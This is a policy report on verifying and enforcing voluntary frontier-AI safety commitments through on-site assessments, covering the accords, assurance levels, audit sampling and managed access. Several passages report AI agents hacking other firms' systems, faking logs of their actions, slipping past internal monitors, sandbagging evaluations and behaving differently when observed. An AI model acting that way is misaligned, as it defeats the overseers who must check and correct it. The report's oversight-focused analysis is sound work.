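# Enforcing voluntary international safety standards for frontier AI developers through on-site assessment

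## Voluntary safety standards for frontier AI and what enforcing them would involve

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train models at or near the highest current capability. Voluntary safety standards are written safety requirements that these companies choose to adopt and that no law obliges them to meet. Since 2024 the companies have signed several sets of safety promises, usually with governments as sponsors or co-signatories. No international body can compel a company to keep any of these promises.

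The promises cover a fairly consistent set of dangers: models that help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological and chemical weapons, and models that escape their developers' control. Loss of control became less hypothetical in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked into other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

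One way to enforce such promises would be to send outside experts to the developers, follow up on the problems they find, and publish the names of companies that fall short. Whether this can work across borders, when the rules are voluntary, depends a good deal on what the developers have promised.

### Verifying a rule and enforcing it

Promises of this kind are soft law, meaning rules that states or companies agree to follow but that are not legally binding. Soft law can be too general for anyone to establish afterwards whether a signatory complied. A usable standard is specific enough that two competent people with the same evidence would usually agree on whether a developer had met it. Much of the soft law that developers have signed so far is not a standard in this sense, which limits what anyone could check.

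It also matters which developers the standards cover. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, describes frontier models as general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of today's most advanced ones. This threshold rises as the most advanced models improve, so a developer that doesn't improve its models will fall below it, and a new developer can reach it without having signed any commitments.

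An assessor is an outside person or body that checks a developer against a standard. In an on-site assessment, the assessor does this at the developer's premises, with access to staff, records and systems that are not public. Such an assessment verifies whether the developer did what the standard requires. Enforcement means getting a developer that broke the standard to comply, or making it worse off while it does not. Verification can happen without enforcement, since an assessor can prove that a developer broke its own rule and the developer may still face no consequences. A developer cannot be compelled to follow a voluntary standard, because it can withdraw. Enforcement therefore has to rely on pressure from people whose goodwill the developer wants: customers, investors, or governments that buy its products.

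Enforcement runs through seven steps: standard, assessment, finding, corrective action, confirmation, publication and consequence. Suppose a standard requires developers to test every new model for its ability to help build a pathogen before their own staff may use it. An assessor visits, reads the access logs and discovers that engineers used a model for three weeks before anyone tested it. The assessor records a finding, which is a conclusion that the developer did not meet a requirement. The developer responds with a corrective action plan under which, by 1 March, its software will block staff access to any model that has no test result on file. In March the assessor confirms the repair by trying to open an untested model and being blocked. Someone then publishes both the finding and the repair. If the developer had missed the deadline, it would have faced a consequence, perhaps a government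 customer suspending a contract. The later steps depend on the earlier ones. Without confirmation, for instance, the public record would show only that the developer promised a repair.

### The Seoul commitments

The oldest current promises are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework that sets thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI was one of the sixteen, but no Chinese company appears among the signatories of the two texts that followed in autumn 2026.

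Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own thresholds and reports its own progress. For the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, OpenAI listed what it had done since Seoul. It had published system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and safeguards, for five models. It also described an internal governance structure and a network of people who attack its models to find weaknesses. Readers could check that the system cards existed, but they had to take it on trust that the internal governance worked.

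### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" here just means AI. It is the administration's new official term, which Trump ordered federal agencies to use that same day. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, and the other five companies were represented by their chief executives: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (the chipmaker Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign.

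Trump posted the text on his social network, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its clauses. Each company agreed to four "layers of controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (alignment being, roughly, whether a model pursues what its developers intend) during training and deployment, and that keep the models from hacking into technical systems;
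- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the controls from outside;
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from everyone above and has its own duty to see that the company fixes what they find.

The external assessor checks whether a developer's controls are "operating as intended", and the only stated intentions are the developer's own. A developer with weak controls that worked as designed would therefore pass. An assessor could reasonably also ask whether the controls are adequate, but the accord does not entitle anyone to an answer.

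An analysis in the National Law Review identifies other gaps in the accord, which sets no auditor qualifications, independence test or testing methods and does not require companies to publish audit reports. It also has no penalties, and no federal agency supervises compliance. The companies choose their own assessors, which the National Law Review contrasts with having a government agency or another independent body appoint the auditor. Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that there is also no common auditor or single testing method. Two companies could therefore both report a clean audit after quite different examinations. The signatories did agree to meet regularly and work out shared standards and best practices, which might narrow this gap if these are detailed enough.

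The one-page accord is stronger on fixing problems than one might expect from its length. Both the internal team and the board committee must ensure that the company fixes problems that come up, and a board committee has real authority over management. But the accord sets no deadline for fixes and has no rule for what the committee must do when an assessor reports something serious and management wants to release the model anyway, which is when the committee would matter most.

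Trump and Amodei described the agreement differently. As Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Trump called the document "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". According to Hindustan Times, Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but did not name members or explain how it would operate. The signatories accepted that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A draft bill for federal oversight, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), already existed by then.

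The accord is separate from an earlier White House framework for vetting frontier models before release. Officials went over that framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies in August 2026 but declined to publish it, as Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). An unpublished framework may still help the government that wrote it, but an assessor from another country cannot check a developer against it, and the public cannot tell whether a developer has failed it.

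### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six weeks after the accord, French president Emmanuel Macron hosted about fifty political leaders, executives and researchers, some in Paris and some by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Companies and governments signed it together, which gives it an international character that the accord lacks.

The list of Paris Call signatories differs between versions. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society signatories, and notes that the list is still growing. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom,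 and nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere are on both lists. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither, although Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both the White House accord and the Paris Call.

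The versions also differ by one word relevant to enforcement. In the Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the participants agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian text has the same sentence without "verification". This may be only a late edit. The Dutch text uses the word only in that sentence and doesn't specify who would verify what.

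The Paris Call has four commitments that bear on enforcement, and the strength of the wording varies a great deal between them.

Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way that fits existing practices. A developer could therefore decline a particular assessment and fairly argue that it had kept this commitment.

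The signatories make a firmer promise to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standardized format and to create a shared public repository, which could hold testing protocols, risk assessments and stress test results. Nobody has yet settled who decides which results are sensitive. If developers decide this themselves, they could leave out the results that outsiders most need.

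For incident alerts, the signatories "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, which commits them to little more than considering these steps. Governments make one firmer promise, to offer confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without retaliation. Such reports could give an assessor reason to inspect something the developer had not offered to show.

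The language on shutdown mechanisms is also definite. Developers commit to build fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down model operations within their control, including during training and internal use. An assessor could test this directly by asking the developer to demonstrate a shutdown. However, the commitment covers only operations the developer controls. Once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run a copy that the developer cannot shut down. The signatories acknowledge the related risk that people will strip the safeguards from such models, but they take on no specific duty about it.

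The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards that competent national authorities have established or recognized, under those authorities' oversight and with independent third-party evaluation. Read alone, this is the strongest sentence in any of the texts, but how much it adds depends on which national authority is competent and what it has recognized. Anthropic and OpenAI are headquartered in the United States, whose government did not sign. If American authorities recognize no standard, it is unclear what the two companies have to comply with at home.

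The French safety group CeSIA said that the Paris Call lacks means of enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared risk limits. That criticism seems right, and it also applies to the Seoul commitments, since the sixteen companies each have their own thresholds. Libnanews (2026) reports that the French presidency's communiqué contained no timetable or sanctions. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to press for international standards during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. If they do, a developer may face several inconsistent assessments.

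### A standards body that the developers would run

Both autumn texts leave the standards themselves to be written later. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a body to write them, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since been working on one. Little of this is on the record, but OpenAI said publicly on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies to create a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Talks had begun before Amodei called in September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to people who spoke to The Information for *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

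The rest comes from unnamed people and dates from late September. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cites them as saying that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* adds that, under the reported plan, the authority would support outside organizations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents, and set qualifications for independent assessors. It would also define how the developers' existing voluntary commitments should work in practice.

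If the companies carry this out, it would fill the two largest gaps in the White House accord. Someone other than the company would define "robust" controls, and assessors would have to meet a requirement to count as "independent". Whether the authority would do any testing itself was still in dispute. Some members of the working group thought that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's own testing body, had too few resources to examine frontier models thoroughly, and wanted the authority to run additional evaluations.

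According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), the planned authority is modeled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organization for US brokerage firms. FINRA has federal law behind it, but nobody had yet set out what enforcement powers the AI body would have. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The White House had told them to find consensus within the industry first. A body whose members fund it, staff it and can leave it is in a weak position to discipline them. It could still write good standards, and an outside assessor could use them even if the authority never punished anyone.

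### Where each text stops

Set against the seven steps of the enforcement cycle, the signed texts have different gaps.

| Step | Seoul commitments (2024) | White House accord (2026) | Paris Call (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Each company sets its own risk thresholds | Each company defines its own controls; shared practices to follow | Common framework to follow; national standards where they exist |
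| Assessment | Mostly the company's own, with outside input as it sees fit | Independent assessor that the company engages | Independent evaluators "where appropriate" |
| Finding | No formal step | Reports to a board committee | Evaluation results in a standardized format |
| Corrective action | No development or deployment if risk stays above the threshold | Company must fix problems; no deadline | No duty to repair; shutdown mechanisms only |
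| Confirmation | None | In-house only | None |
| Publication | Safety framework and general progress | None | Non-sensitive results in a public repository |
| Consequence | None | None | None |

The accord requires a company to repair what its assessor finds but not to tell the public, whereas under the Paris Call the public should see results but no company has to repair anything. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both, so on paper their commitments come fairly close to a cycle of assessment, repair and publication. But nothing connects the two agreements. The external assessor's report under the accord goes to the board committee, and neither company has a duty to place it in the Paris repository.

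Of the empty cells, confirmation is easier to fill than consequence. A developer that has already admitted an assessor can admit the same one again to provide outside confirmation, but consequences require someone other than the developer who is willing to act, and the texts don't name anyone. They also don't mention the developer's premises. An assessor who works only with documents and remote access to a model would satisfy every clause, so on-site assessment would have to come from a further agreement, most likely a contract between the developer and the assessor.

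Borders complicate each of these steps. A developer might have its headquarters in California, a data centre in Norway, a safety team in London and users in India. Norway is the host state for the data centre, so Norwegian law governs the site and Norwegian officials decide which foreigners may come and inspect it. British law governs what the safety team may tell a visitor. The American government can restrict who abroad may use the model at all. It did something similar in June 2026, when, according to the Center for American Progress, it applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models and forced their removal from public access. Indian users would bear part of any harm, but their government would have nothing to inspect on its own territory. If the developer also sells in the European Union, regulators there have binding powers of their own. The developer's consent settles only part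 of this, because the assessor may still need a visa, a permit to see controlled technology, and a decision on which government receives the report.

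## How an on-site assessment of an AI developer works

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House accord centres on independent audits and "robust internal controls". An assessor can't audit against the word "robust", because a developer and its critics could examine the same controls, disagree about whether they were robust, and have no way to settle it. Before an assessor visits, somebody has to rewrite the clause as a requirement that specifies a test, what evidence is acceptable and a pass mark.

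Take one control, the software that monitors AI agents inside the company. Developers let these agents write code and run experiments, often with wide access to internal systems. The monitoring software reads what the agents do and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. A testable version of "robust" for this control might look like this (the numbers are only illustrative):

| Part | Wording |
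|---|---|
| Requirement | The software monitors every session in which an AI agent can act on internal systems, and a member of staff reviews every serious alert within 24 hours. |
| Test | The assessor picks 300 sessions at random from the activity records of the company's computers and looks for each one in the monitoring log. The assessor also runs 20 harmless sessions that should set off a serious alert. |
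| Acceptable evidence | Logs that the assessor extracts, or watches someone extract. The company's own summary does not count. |
| Pass mark | All 300 sessions appear in the monitoring log, and staff review all 20 alerts in time. |

The assessor starts from the computers' activity records because a session that escaped monitoring would be missing from the monitoring log. The assessor samples 300 sessions at random because, if 1% of sessions escaped monitoring, a sample of that size would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

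The monitoring requirement also needs to cover every test run, because a requirement that left out tests would have missed a gap at OpenAI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its agents' traffic. But the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on certain cybersecurity tests, and in July 2026 agents in those tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

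A pilot can show whether the wording is clear enough. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes a narrower kind of audit, sets a target of at least 90% agreement between auditors' ratings. Lower agreement would suggest that the wording is unclear.

Under the Seoul commitments, each developer writes its own standard, which makes companies hard to compare. If developer A promises to review alerts within 24 hours and does so for 95% of them, while developer B promises to review alerts "in good time" and takes a week, the assessor records a finding against A and probably none against B, although A is doing better. Developers would soon learn to write vague standards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Google DeepMind to make the thresholds in its safety framework measurable. That would make Google easier to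 assess, but comparing companies also requires a shared minimum standard.

The accord's signatories are hiring auditors before settling what they will assess. They agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 but have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The auditors have no deadline to finish. Hiring them early could help if they point out vague wording while it can still be changed, but an auditor who helps write a standard will later be judging their own work.

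### Levels of assurance

A pass mark defines what the developer has to achieve but doesn't specify how thoroughly the assessor should check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal on this. It was published in January alongside the launch of AVERI, a non-profit that a former OpenAI policy chief created to promote independent audits (Fortune, 2026).

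Brundage and colleagues want assessors to verify a company's safety claims and to judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Their proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or sabotage of models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

They argue that assessors should examine the whole company, and the argument is persuasive. An assessor who tests only the best-known model can be right about that model and wrong about the company:

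- The company may use a riskier model internally.
- It may relax a filter after the test.
- A model that is safe in a chat window may be dangerous once it can use tools and work for hours on its own.
- The company may protect its public product well but store the model's weights carelessly, so that a thief could run a copy with no safeguards at all.

An assessor therefore has to understand the company's models and software, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions.

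How much the assessor can rely on the result depends on the time and access they have. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, each adding to the access given at the level below.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Remote access to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents and key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policy | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
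| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to model internals; samples of training logs; records of computing use; staff across several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good test results | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs |
| 3, high | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment |
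| 4, very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The costs are loose estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they expected level 2 to be feasible by mid-2026. They thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

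Level 2 seems about right for a voluntary standard. A developer that has volunteered for assessment is more likely to be careless than fraudulent, and level 2 is good at catching carelessness. It can't find models or data centres that a developer has hidden. Finding those takes other methods. Brundage and colleagues intend the most demanding level for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

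The proposal is also limited mainly to models whose weights the developer keeps private, and it does not settle which level each developer needs. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet written detailed criteria that the whole field accepts. They mostly assume a rich Western country and leave aside the political and cultural obstacles to auditing developers in China, which is a serious gap for an international standard.

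### The first pilots

Before 2026, outside assessors mostly tested models remotely, through the kind of interface customers use. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, described outside assessment as a complement to internal safety processes.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gained more access to AI companies in 2026. In May, METR (2026) reviewed one section of an Anthropic risk report, using the company's confidential material. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR publicly disagreed, concluding that the report did not adequately support this claim, though it did not show that the risk was high.

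METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered a detailed questionnaire. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without humans knowing (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

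The first on-site assessment took place at Anthropic in March 2026. Charnock and colleagues report that one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. The employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. Some agent activity went unmonitored, and simple tricks could fool the monitors. METR thought one weakness would be very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a remote tester would probably have missed it. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings, but METR's public account describes no procedure that would have applied if Anthropic had refused.

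The second assessment followed the Hugging Face break-in. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, in July and August 2026. They examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and 1.2 million message board entries. This was far too much for people to read, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis, at a cost of about $400,000, and found them often unreliable. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that only three researchers took part, that they could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance, and that they could not query the main model involved.

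Neither pilot exactly matches an assurance level. The assessors saw more of the companies' internal workings than level 1 requires, but spent much less time and examined much less than they would at level 2. The pilots showed that on-site assessment can find real problems, but not yet that it can support a verdict on a whole company.

### From scope to final report

An assessment begins with a contract that fixes the scope by listing the requirements and systems the assessor will check. The contract also sets out what the assessor may see, test and publish. A narrow scope can decide the result in advance, because any problem outside it goes unexamined. An assessor on site can see how systems connect and may notice, say, that the agents with the widest access belong to a team outside the scope. But this is only useful if the contract lets the assessor ask to examine more. Charnock and colleagues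 recommend that developers grant such requests or give a specific reason for refusing.

The assessor then requests safety policies, incident reports, test results and records of decisions to release models. The developer could send most of these over a secure link, but it may be unwilling to let board minutes or security plans leave the building. The assessor can read those on site without taking a copy. Documents mainly help the assessor decide where to look. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as an auditor with none, and that auditors mostly need access to people.

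Video interviews are enough for simple factual questions. On site, an assessor can also ask an engineer to open the alert queue and handle the next alert, and what the engineer does may be quite different from the written procedure. Staff may mention worries they have not raised with management. But an assessor's presence may lead people to watch their words or move a conversation to a channel the assessor can't read.

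The assessor then samples records of training runs, model releases and agent activity. A remote assessor normally receives files that the developer has selected and exported. On site, the assessor can draw the sample from the live system, which makes it much harder for the developer to leave out awkward records. At OpenAI, the researchers asked how the company had compiled the data it gave them, then requested a fuller set of transcripts.

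Testing the model is the easiest part of an assessment to do remotely. To study how much deeper access helps, Goyal and colleagues trained small AI models to act as auditors with varying amounts of access, data and computing power. Data and computing power mattered more than access to the model's internals for estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. But access was decisive for catching a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. These were simulations, and both tasks used small models built for the purpose, so the results may not carry over to frontier models. They do fit the common-sense view that remote testing works well if the assessor can trust what the developer sends back, and much less well otherwise.

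Security checks probably gain the most from a visit. The assessor finds out who can copy the model's weights, whether agents can break out of their isolated environments, and whether anyone would notice. A remote assessor would need a connection into some of the developer's most sensitive systems, which attackers could target. Security checks are also the least proven part of the procedure. Charnock and colleagues knew of no trial of them when they wrote in September 2026, and tests on live systems can set off false alarms or disrupt real work.

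When the evidence falls short of the pass mark, the assessor writes a draft finding that sets out the requirement, the evidence and the gap between them. The developer then replies. Brundage and colleagues propose letting the developer correct factual errors and supply missing evidence, and documenting its objections so that readers can see how the assessor dealt with them. An assessor who is still on site can check a disputed log the same afternoon. The OpenAI investigation overran partly because the researchers made two extra visits to clarify questions and deal with limitations in earlier versions of their report.

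The final report states the scope of the assessment and anything left out of it, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and the recommended fixes. Someone then has to follow up on those fixes. Being on site helps the assessor little in writing the report, and it may slow publication, because the developer has more to check when the assessor has seen more secrets. Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, the board receives the full report and the public receives a summary that the assessor has confirmed is fair.

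Redaction gives the developer the most power at this stage. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers be allowed to remove only sensitive information, and that the assessor state whether any redaction affects the conclusions. OpenAI, by contrast, had the right to remove almost anything not already public.

### How many records to check

An assessor can rarely read every record, so it helps to know how likely a sample is to reveal a problem. Suppose there are N records, of which d show a breach of the requirement, and the assessor checks n of them at random. The chance of finding at least one breach is

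P = 1 − C(N−d, n) / C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of different ways to choose n records from N. The top of the fraction counts the samples that contain no breach and the bottom counts all possible samples, so the fraction is the chance of missing every breach.

If 5 of a developer's 200 records show breaches, an assessor who checks 20 records at random has only about a 41% chance of finding at least one breach. To have a 90% chance, the assessor has to check 74. Larger developers don't require many more checks. With 20,000 records and the same share of breaches, checking 91 is enough for a 90% chance.

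The formula assumes that the assessor chooses the sample at random and recognises any breach in it, and that the records are complete. It does not apply if the developer chooses the sample, because the developer can leave out the breaches.

The other two assumptions failed to some extent at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues report that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques for faking the record of their actions. Such failures can make an assessor much less likely to find a breach. Suppose 20 of the 200 records are missing, including two of the five that contain breaches. Checking 74 of the remaining 180 then finds a breach about 80% of the time instead of 90%. If the records are complete but the assessor recognises only half of the breaches, the figure is about 64%.

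Sampling is also poor at finding a single serious event. If one of 200 records shows a breach, checking 74 at random has a 37% chance of finding it, and the assessor would need to check 180 for a 90% chance. Random samples therefore suit frequent activities, such as reviewing alerts, where the assessor is looking for repeated failures. For rare and important decisions, such as releasing a new model, the assessor should check every record.

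### Managed access

A developer is unlikely to give assessors access to its live systems unless it is confident that its secrets won't leak. Managed access sets agreed limits that let an assessor confirm a fact without taking away trade secrets or sensitive information.

Suppose a standard allows at most 50 approved employees to copy a model's weights. An employee can bring up the list of accounts with permission to copy them, and the assessor can compare it with the list of approved staff. The assessor then tries to copy a dummy file from an account that lacks permission. Neither check requires the assessor to see the weights or learn how the company stores them. The assessor takes only a note out of the building, which records that 47 accounts had permission, that all belonged to approved staff, and that the system blocked the attempted copy.

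Other fields have given outsiders controlled access to confidential material for decades, and Charnock and colleagues collect examples. Banks give inspectors from the European Central Bank a lockable room and read-only access to their systems. In American patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer and can't take copies. Nuclear inspectors visit agreed points within a declared site, and the state may send its own people with them. An AI developer could similarly issue company laptops to assessors, escort them, log what they open and check their notes for secrets. It could also ask them to wait before joining a competitor.

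Some of the information is also less sensitive in small amounts. Charnock and colleagues point out that the environments in which developers train their models are valuable mainly in bulk, so an assessor could examine a random sample with little commercial risk to the developer.

Technology might eventually reduce what assessors need to see. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used protected hardware to run evaluations without revealing either side's information to the other. The trial covered only small systems that were not in commercial use. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement about private data without revealing the data, might also help, but they still need too much computing power for practical use at scale.

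The assessor also has to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that saw them could train its model to pass. Brundage and colleagues therefore want developers to commit not to view or keep the questions without the assessor's consent.

A developer could use managed access to hide problems. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from financial auditing, under which the assessor draws an adverse conclusion if a company refuses access without adequate justification. This rule seems especially important for a voluntary standard, since the assessor has no power to demand access.

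### Weaknesses and possible remedies

An on-site assessment shows only how a developer works during the visit. Developers constantly change their models, monitors and permissions, so an accurate report can be out of date within weeks. A developer that knows when assessors are coming can also prepare. Surprise visits would make this harder, but they are difficult to arrange because assessors may need vetting, laptops and system access before they can do anything useful.

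Charnock and colleagues would prefer assessors to be permanently on site, as at American nuclear power plants, where the regulator stations at least two resident inspectors. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving an outside team "ongoing access". Brundage and colleagues suggest that assurance should lapse when something it relied on changes, such as when a developer replaces a safety filter. This approach would probably cost less than a permanent team, but it still requires someone to notice the change.

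Permanent assessors may also grow too close to the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was a recipe for "cultural capture". Assessors could rotate between companies, or colleagues who have never worked at the developer could review their findings, but either remedy requires more assessors.

Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them. Krywko reports that in August 2026 the non-profit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI company. Older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. Charnock and colleagues add that OpenAI's Astra model, when prompted, could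 deliberately underperform in tests without being caught by monitors that look for this behaviour.

Chiodo's answer is to sample how the model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. On-site access makes this more practical, because the assessor can read records of real use and examine earlier versions of the model from mid-training. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of past use don't help anyone anticipate new problems. Both points seem right, and nobody has a full solution. The difficulty mostly affects conclusions about how a model behaves. It matters less for requirements for staff, such as reviewing alerts on time, which is a reason to include many of these in a standard.

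The developer usually chooses the assessor and often pays it. Assessors may then soften their findings to win the next contract, even if the fee does not depend on the result. An assessor can also depend on developers for things other than a fee. METR states that the companies it works with have given it access to their models and free use of them, which it needs for its research. Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors hold no shares in the companies they assess, that audit firms avoid relying heavily on one client, and that assessors disclose their financial ties. At level 3 and above, they want someone other than the developer to pay. If a common fund paid assessors and assigned them to companies, developers would no longer choose their assessors or pay them directly, but they would have to agree to pay into the fund.

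Some officials will distrust even an assessor that is independent of the developer. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that American officials have been suspicious of many safety assessors because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Other governments could have similar doubts about an assessor's politics, funding or nationality, so an international scheme would need assessors whom several governments trust, and probably a separate body to accredit them.

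Too few people can do the work, also. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, since nobody else can check that role properly, and AI companies compete for the same experts. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* estimates that a pilot at one developer would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the work of setting up access. That is roughly two auditors working full-time for three months on a single topic. Covering the six signatories of the White House accord at the same time would take about a dozen auditors.

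Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics as part-time auditors and letting large accounting firms work with specialist groups, with one lead auditor responsible for the result. They would also protect auditors from lawsuits over honest findings, because a small non-profit might otherwise avoid auditing the riskiest developers. AI agents can do some of the reading, but the OpenAI investigation suggests that they are not yet reliable enough to replace many people. For the next few years, a scheme covering every frontier developer would probably have to make its visits less frequent or less thorough than its designers would like.

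## Looking for models and data centres that were never declared

An on-site assessment starts from what the developer has declared about its models, data centres and safety practices. The assessor can check whether this declaration is accurate, but visiting the declared sites can't establish that it is complete. Suppose a developer lists four models and three data centres, and the assessor visits all three sites and confirms every detail. The developer could still be running a fifth model on chips it rents abroad, and the visits would not reveal it.

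*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits accuracy and completeness into two checks each. To confirm accuracy, an assessor checks that the developer did the work it declared and that this work complied with the rules. To confirm completeness, the assessor checks that the declared data centres did no other large-scale work and that the developer has no other data centres. A developer that cheats needs to get past only one of these checks, so the scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest check.

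A declaration can also be incomplete without anyone lying. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, the AI auditor August (2026) describes a university chatbot that had started opening students' personal records to answer general questions. The engineers fixed the problem but kept no official record of it, because no rule required one. August asks every client for records of such near misses, and most have none. She wants audits to cover testing environments as well as released products. The standard could require frontier developers to list every model and test environment, including those that only staff use.

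### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

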